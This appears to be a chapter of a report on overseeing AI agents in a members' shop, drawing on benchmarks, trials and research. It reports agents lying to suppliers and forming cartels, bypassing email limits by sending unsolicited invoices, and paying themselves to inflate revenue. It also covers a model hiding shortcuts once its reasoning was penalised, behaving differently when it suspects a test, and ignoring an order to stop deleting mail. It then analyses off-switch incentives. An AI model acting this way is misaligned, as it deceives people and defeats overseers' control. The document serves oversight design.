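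| Model and date of report (2026) | False claims to suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Yes | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | None found | Less than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Yes | In 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Yes | None |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | Yes | None |
| Grok 4.7, September | Yes | None |

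The May and June results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Conduct has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but kept lying to suppliers. So a committee that sees an agent refuse one kind of misconduct can't assume it will refuse another.

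It is unclear how much the misconduct helped the models make money. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, which suggests that honesty reduced its earnings. But GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance of any model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. The models also differ in how well they bargain and plan, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of lying. Andon Labs could measure that effect by running the same model with and without a firm instruction to tell suppliers the truth.

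A model might also behave worse in a simulation because it has worked out that the suppliers and customers aren't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper behind the test, including details of how the simulated customers respond to prices. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its caution may have come from its suspicions, so its conduct in the test is a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine.

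### Seven agents with real customers

In Bottleneck Labs' three-day trial, which involved real people, seven agents had the instruction, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." They earned nothing, but they sent $12,431 in invoices for work they had not done and 2,797 emails that Bottleneck Labs classed as spam.

An agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 sent $12,350 worth of those invoices. It had set up a service that checked public software projects for faults, and it emailed the projects' owners. When it reached its email limit, it bought a second email service and sent 113 more messages before that account was blocked too. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself. It sent 50 invoices this way, for between $49 and $599 each, and called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery". An agent running on Grok 4.5 sent invoices for the other $81,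 also after reaching an email limit.

If one recipient had mistakenly paid an invoice for the average amount, $247, the Qwen agent would have had more revenue than all the other agents combined and would have ranked first by score. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent because recipients complained, and complaints were not part of the score.

The Grok agent also paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue total. This is a very small case of an agent altering the measure of its own performance, but an owner who counted every incoming payment would have recorded a sale. Most of the other agents were inactive for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. As in MMM-Bench, an agent that did nothing would have kept more money than one that tried to earn some.

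The trial was too small to show how common this conduct is. Two of the seven agents sent unsolicited invoices. If the seven were a random sample of agents, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 71 per cent. Each model was run only once, so the results aren't enough to rank the models. The trial also had no second group with a more careful instruction, such as one that banned uninvited messages, so it can't show how much of the damage a better instruction would have prevented.

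### Penalising what an agent admits

A committee that wants honest agents might deduct points whenever an agent reports breaking a rule. A training error at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer.

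Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main ones. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.

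If the number of shortcuts had grown in line with those signs, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The problem would have grown by a quarter, but anyone who judged the model by its choice of words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

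The members' shop doesn't train its models, but it could get the same result by how it chooses agents. Suppose one version of the buying agent makes 20 mistakes a month and reports 18, and another makes 30 and reports 5. A committee that judges the two versions by their own reports will keep the second, which makes more mistakes and leaves most of them unreported.

The organisation should count mistakes using records the agent can't change, such as till receipts and suppliers' invoices, and make it safe for the agent to report them. Suppose the agent loses *r* points for a mistake it admits and *P* points for a concealed mistake that is found, and audits find a share *q* of concealed mistakes. An agent that only maximises its score will then admit a mistake when *r* < *qP*. If audits find one in ten, the penalty for concealment must be more than ten times the penalty for admission. However,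 this rule would punish an agent as severely for failing to notice a mistake as for lying about one.

### Keeping some measures out of the score

The simplest way to catch the basket exploit is to measure something the agent isn't trying to improve. Each month a volunteer could pick 20 products at random from outside the basket and compare their prices with last year's. A 10 per cent rise would show up at once. The committee could also track complaints, the number of households that shop less often, and the hours volunteers spend correcting the agent.

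This takes a volunteer an hour or two a month. If the committee hides the measure from the agent to keep it from exploiting complaints, the agent also can't respond to them.

A separate measure gradually becomes less independent as the committee uses it to choose agents. If the committee replaces an agent whenever complaints rise, it will end up with agents that produce few complaints, and some of them may simply have made it harder to complain. The committee can make the price check harder to exploit by drawing new products each month, and it can phone a few households that have never complained. But some harms take too long to appear in any monthly check, and the committee still has to wait for the January renewals to detect those.

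### Auditing samples

An audit examines a sample of decisions in detail. If 2 per cent of the marketing agent's replies to customers contain a false promise, a random sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. At four minutes per reply, the larger sample takes ten hours to read. The committee can save time by sampling more heavily where a false promise would raise the agent's score, such as in replies to refund requests in December.

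Staged tests, where a volunteer pretends to be a customer, need fewer cases, but an agent may behave better when it recognises them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported how often Claude models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 to 7 per cent. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick study of a single task, so the exact figures may not apply to other work.

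Anthropic's audits of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 point to the same difficulty. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The shop can avoid most of this problem by auditing real transactions, chosen after the agent has finished.

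An auditor should also check the work itself, not just the agent's account of it. In cases that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Its explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong to peralice until a closer look revealed the mismatch. In the shop, the auditor would compare the agent's "refund sent" with the bank statement.

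### Limiting how hard the agent pushes

The better an agent is at searching for high scores, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the score. Suppose there are 1,000 price plans, and the score is accurate for all but one, a harmful plan that gets the highest score because of a loophole. An agent that examines all 1,000 and picks the highest-scoring plan will choose the harmful one every time. If it instead picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, it will choose the harmful one only 1 per cent of the time.

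With this safeguard, the shop usually gets a good plan rather than the best one. The risk of harm also adds up over repeated choices. If the agent makes a new choice every week, it has a 41 per cent chance of picking the harmful plan at least once in a year. And if half of the top 100 plans use the same loophole, a random choice will be harmful half the time.

The committee can also stop rewarding profit above a target, say £6,000 a month. This removes the agent's reason to squeeze more money out of members in a good month, but also its reason to look for honest savings. In a bad month, the agent may still cheat to reach £6,000.

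Limits on particular actions are easier to enforce, but agents can get round them. The email limits in Bottleneck Labs' trial did not cover invoices, so two agents sent messages in invoices instead. A limit for the marketing agent should therefore cover the number of people it contacts in a week by any route, including invoices, text messages and requests passed to another agent.

### Prohibitions that no profit can outweigh

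Some conduct should be forbidden outright. The shop might ban false statements to suppliers, price agreements with competitors, and invoices for goods that nobody ordered. A written ban helps only if the agent follows it, so software should enforce these bans where possible. For example, the email tool could refuse to send a message that confirms a refund until the payment system has recorded one, and the invoicing tool could require an order number from the customer.

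These rules sometimes block useful actions. A volunteer might promise a refund by phone while the payment system is down, and the agent could not confirm it. The rules also take time to write and maintain, and each new tool may need a new one.

The larger weakness is that a prohibition covers only what somebody thought to ban. A ban on agreeing prices with the supermarket down the road would not stop the pricing agent from copying the supermarket's prices every morning. If the supermarket's program did the same, both shops could charge more without exchanging any messages, so a software check on outgoing messages would not find this. The committee would have to notice that prices at the two shops had started to rise together, and then find out whether costs explained it.

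## Keeping people able to stop or reverse decisions

The committee also needs ways to step in when an agent does something that no rule anticipated. An override is any way for people to block, stop, reverse or replace an agent's decision. The table lists the main overrides in the order they take effect.

| Override | When it acts | What it protects against | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
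| Spending and parameter limits | Before the agent decides | One very large mistake | Whoever sets them, by raising a limit to suit a favoured supplier |
| Approval | Before each action | Decisions that a reviewer can recognise as bad | A reviewer who holds up payments to people they dislike |
| Delay | Between decision and execution | Decisions that nobody noticed in time | Insiders who act on the news before the decision takes effect |
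| Veto | During the delay | Harmful decisions that passed every other check | A small group that blocks whatever it dislikes, including its own removal |
| Emergency pause | While the harm is happening | Losses that grow by the hour | Keyholders who freeze an opponent's money |
| Reversal | Afterwards | Theft and mistakes that people discover late | Leaders who undo votes they lost |
| Expiry of the mandate | On a fixed date | Authority that outlasts its purpose | Opponents who stall the renewal vote |
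| Leaving with a share | At any time | A majority that exploits a minority | Members who take their cash out before a loss they know is coming |

Limits work even when nobody is watching, and they cap the harm an agent can do before someone responds. If the marketing agent may spend £50 a day and a volunteer checks its account once a week, it can waste at most £350 before anyone stops it.

A delay protects the shop only if somebody checks the queue. If every payment above £1,000 waits 48 hours and the volunteer who checks the queue is away for the weekend, a payment can go out on Monday without anyone having reviewed it. Delays also hold back corrections, so an organisation with long delays usually needs an emergency pause.

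Pausing an agent can itself cause harm. If a volunteer stops the shop's buying agent at six in the evening, there will be no bread in the morning, so the pause should trigger a fallback, such as repeating last week's order.

The right to leave protects members who can't win a vote. If the shop has assets of £60,000, each of its 600 households might take £100 when leaving. But if only £15,000 of that is cash, the first 150 households to leave will take all the cash, and members who fear being too late may rush to leave.

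### The rescue of The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, let members leave if they disagreed with its plans, and in June 2016 an attacker exploited this right to rob the fund. Abrams's *How the DAO Hack Changed Ethereum* (2022) reports that the fund had raised 14 per cent of all ether, or around $250 million. A departing member could take their share into a new fund, but the program moved the share before reducing the member's balance, so the attacker could claim the same share repeatedly. According to Markets Media's *Blockchain Reveals Feet of Clay* (2016), the attacker took about 3.6 million ether.

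The new fund's rules barred withdrawals for about four weeks. This delay was not meant for emergencies, but it gave Ethereum's users time to try several remedies:

- Friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back", in the words of Fortune (2016), and partly succeeded.
- Developers offered a "soft fork", under which miners, who then processed Ethereum's transactions, would refuse any that released The DAO's money. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) explained how miners could vote for it through a setting in their software. Developers dropped the plan after finding that it would expose the network to attack.
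- In July, a "hard fork" changed Ethereum's own records. It moved the ether to a contract from which the original investors could withdraw it.

AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on an investor's blog, defended the last step, which recovered roughly $40 million after the community voted for it. The case for it was strong on the facts, because the victims were known, the money was still in one place, and returning it took nothing from anyone but the thief.

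Opponents of the fork objected mainly to the precedent and the process. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd pointed out that the flaw was in one program running on Ethereum, not in Ethereum itself, and that the program's investors wanted everyone else to change the rules for them. He also described pressure on the fork's opponents, including what looked like veiled threats, and wanted ether holders to vote. Others worried that the fork would damage Ethereum's reputation for permanent records, which was much of its appeal to banks.

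Even the developers were uneasy about the fork. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not make the choice alone. Todd's objection about process seems the most lasting, because a good result in 2016 didn't settle who may rewrite the record next time, or for whom. People who rejected the fork could at least keep using the old record, which became a separate network called Ethereum Classic, as Junion (2021) recounts in *The DAO hack*, but a shop with one building and one set of freezers can't split in two.

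### A freeze on Arbitrum

Arbitrum had arranged in advance for an elected Security Council to act in emergencies without a vote. In April 2026, an attacker stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether. Late on 20 April, New York time, the council froze 30,766 ether linked to the theft. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) values the frozen ether at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the amount stolen.

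Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (21 April 2026) describes how the council moved the money out of the attacker's address to one where nobody could spend it. The council replaced a contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in somebody else's name. It used this version to make the transfer, then put the original contract back. Only a further decision through Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

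Most commenters on the forum were grateful, but several asked when the council may do this again. One praised its "narrow scope". Another, Robby Greenfield, objected that nine of the council's 12 members can change Arbitrum's core contracts immediately, and that the same technique would work on any address. Greenfield's description is more accurate, because the power is broad even though the council used it narrowly. Commenters asked for published conditions for intervening, a rule on who may request an intervention, a report after each one, and an end date for the power.

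Greenfield also gave the best argument for having such a council. During the same incident, Aave's voters could not change its risk settings fast enough, while about $8 billion of deposits were exposed.

Delays can fail too. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) reports a flaw in the contract that holds approved decisions in a queue. One of the contract's functions could have removed the right to add proposals to the queue. The council fixed the flaw about 66 hours after the Arbitrum Foundation raised the alarm, and no funds were at risk.

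The most useful part of Arbitrum's design is that a few people can freeze money but only a wider vote can move it again. The members' shop could copy this by letting any two committee members pause an agent's payments for seven days. The pause would then end unless the full committee renewed it, so two people couldn't block payments permanently.

### The off-switch game

An override is less reliable if the agent has a reason to get round it. An agent that simply pursues an objective has one, because it can't reach the objective once somebody has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would do better to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

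The agent is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A faultless reviewer allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for the review yields 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average.

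If the reviewer makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If gains and losses are equal, the agent should wait for review only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 95 per cent sure its action is good would therefore wait only for a reviewer who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

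Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, the agent never gains by disabling its off switch, and does strictly better by waiting for the person's decision whenever it thinks its action could turn out well or badly. Their example of a person who can't be relied on to choose correctly is a toddler being taken to preschool by a driverless car, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people make mistakes, the agent will keep its switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. But an agent that is too uncertain gets very little done.

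These results assume that the agent shares the person's interests, the person understands the action, there is only one decision, and review doesn't reduce the payoff. If each review reduces the payoff by 1 in the example above, waiting yields 5 − 10*e*, and the reviewer's error rate has to be below 0.3.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The main criticism is that the agent defers only if its model of what people want is roughly right, and people most need an off switch when that model is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in one agent out of ten. In half of all situations, the faulty agent then mistakes a loss of 50 for a gain of 54. It ignores an order to stop because it calculates that the order must be wrong.

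This happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the person's average result by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average, whatever orders they give. If the developers instead make the agent always obey an order to stop, the person can gain 0.9 on average. Carey adds that even this fails if the agent can find a course of action in which nobody gets the chance to give the order.

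Private information creates another difficulty. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an agent helps a person delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
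|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for the person's decision, the person does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an agent that wants to help a perfectly rational person can have a reason to bypass them. If the agent could tell the person which code it has, the average would rise to 2 and the agent could wait every time. But Garber and colleagues also show that when the agent can communicate only part of what it has observed, better communication can make it defer less.

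Today's agents don't calculate expected values like this before each step, so the game is a guide to incentives rather than a forecast. Its practical lesson, with Carey's correction, is to put the switch outside the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The shop's volunteers should be able to cancel the buying agent's payment card and its access to the ordering system, because they can do both whether or not the agent cooperates.

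### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent that learns from results may also learn from being stopped. It might avoid tasks that people often interrupt, or block its shutdown button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners want the boxes brought in.

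Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. The agent should neither avoid nor seek interruptions, and should keep choosing actions as if nobody would interrupt it again.

Some learning methods are already safely interruptible. Q-learning values a step by the best action available afterwards. Carrying a box is still the best action outdoors, so the estimate for going out stays near 1 however often rain leads to a shutdown. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. Since that is a shutdown half the time, its estimate falls to about 0.5, though a simple change can correct this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification.

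If people always interrupt an agent in the same situation, it never learns what would have happened there. To make interruption safe without preventing this learning, Orseau and Armstrong have the agent ignore some interruptions at random early in training, and fewer as it learns. A stop button that sometimes doesn't work would be unacceptable in a real warehouse, so this stage is better suited to a simulation. Leaving interrupted episodes out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining episodes are a biased sample. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent's reward is correct.

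### What vetoes hide

Vetoes cause the same gap in an organisation's records, even if the agent never retrains. Suppose the buying agent proposes 200 new products in a year. The volunteers veto 50 and approve 150, of which 120 sell well. The sales records would be the same whether ten or 45 of the vetoed products would have sold well. If it was ten, the agent was right 65 per cent of the time and the vetoes were mostly sensible. If it was 45, the agent was right 82.5 per cent of the time, and the volunteers turned away 45 good products.

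The agent may also learn to propose only what reviewers approve. If volunteers approve 95 per cent of proposals from familiar suppliers and 40 per cent from new ones, an agent that gets credit for approvals will stop suggesting new suppliers. The approval rate will rise, and the committee may conclude that the agent has improved.

Approvals are poor evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. A veto on a £600 order should therefore cover the purchase itself, so that the agent doesn't place two £300 orders instead.

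The committee can recover some of the missing information by recording every veto, with the proposal, the agent's forecast and the reviewer's reason. For harmless proposals, such as a new brand of jam, the software could let one in five vetoed proposals go ahead at random. Some vetoes, such as those on unsafe food, must always stand. If ten of the 50 vetoed proposals go ahead and two sell well, about ten of the 50 would probably have sold well, though this estimate is rough. A second volunteer could review a random sample of approved and vetoed proposals without seeing the first verdict, which would show how often reviewers disagree.

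### More decisions than people can check

All these arrangements need people with time to think. If the shop's agents make 400 decisions a day, spending three minutes reviewing each one takes 20 hours. If all seven volunteers each gave an hour a day, they would have 63 seconds for each decision.

Hurried or bored reviewers miss a great deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's programming agent. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

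In the off-switch example, a reviewer who approves every good action but stops only 13.6 per cent of bad ones raises the average from 2 to about 2.5. A reviewer who made no mistakes would raise it to 6. The first reviewer's time could easily cost more than the gain of about 0.5.

An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and people caught only six that it missed. Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But users seem to have a similar habit in ordinary use. By Anthropic's figures, they approve 97 per cent of individual requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Reviewing a week's plan may therefore be a better use of people's attention than reviewing each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

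Yan tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven. Among those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, 60.4 per cent of the unrequested actions went ahead.

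People's approvals were a bigger problem than the rules they set. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Yan added participants to the second group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, which is a reason to set firm limits wherever the committee already knows its answer.

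People also accept a chatbot's wrong answers when they could work out the right ones themselves, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes programmed to be confidently wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In one experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent (Futurism, *Just Giving Up*). In another, a small payment and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent (PsyPost).

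Other studies found much less automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy and members of the public made an identification, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. Both groups switched to wrong advice in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the result.

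The shop's reviewers should therefore know the work and write down their own answer before they see the agent's. Rejecting a decision should also take no more effort than approving it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary, so reviewers should see the action itself.

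For most of the 400 decisions, the committee has to rely on limits on what the agents can do. Each day, the volunteers could review the 15 largest or least reversible decisions before they take effect and a random 20 of the others afterwards, which would take an hour and three-quarters in total. If 5 per cent of the others are bad, a day's sample has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a week's sample almost certainly will. These reviews won't stop every bad decision, but they will reveal a pattern within days. The committee can also plant a few bad proposals each month to measure how many its reviewers catch.

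### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, which applies to "high-risk" systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
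- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

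Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those used in listed fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

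Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains which systems fall into each group. An agent that orders bread or prices cheese would probably fall into neither. An agent that screens job applicants or evaluates staff would probably fall into one of them, so the law could cover Andon Labs' café in Stockholm if its agent does such work. Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, which people reviewed before carrying it out, is the kind of decision the employment category is meant to cover, although Luna's shop is in San Francisco, outside the EU.

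Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. Providers must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but this doesn't give reviewers more time to check decisions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a maximum number of decisions per person. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether oversight is effective when one person with a stop button reviews 400 decisions a day.
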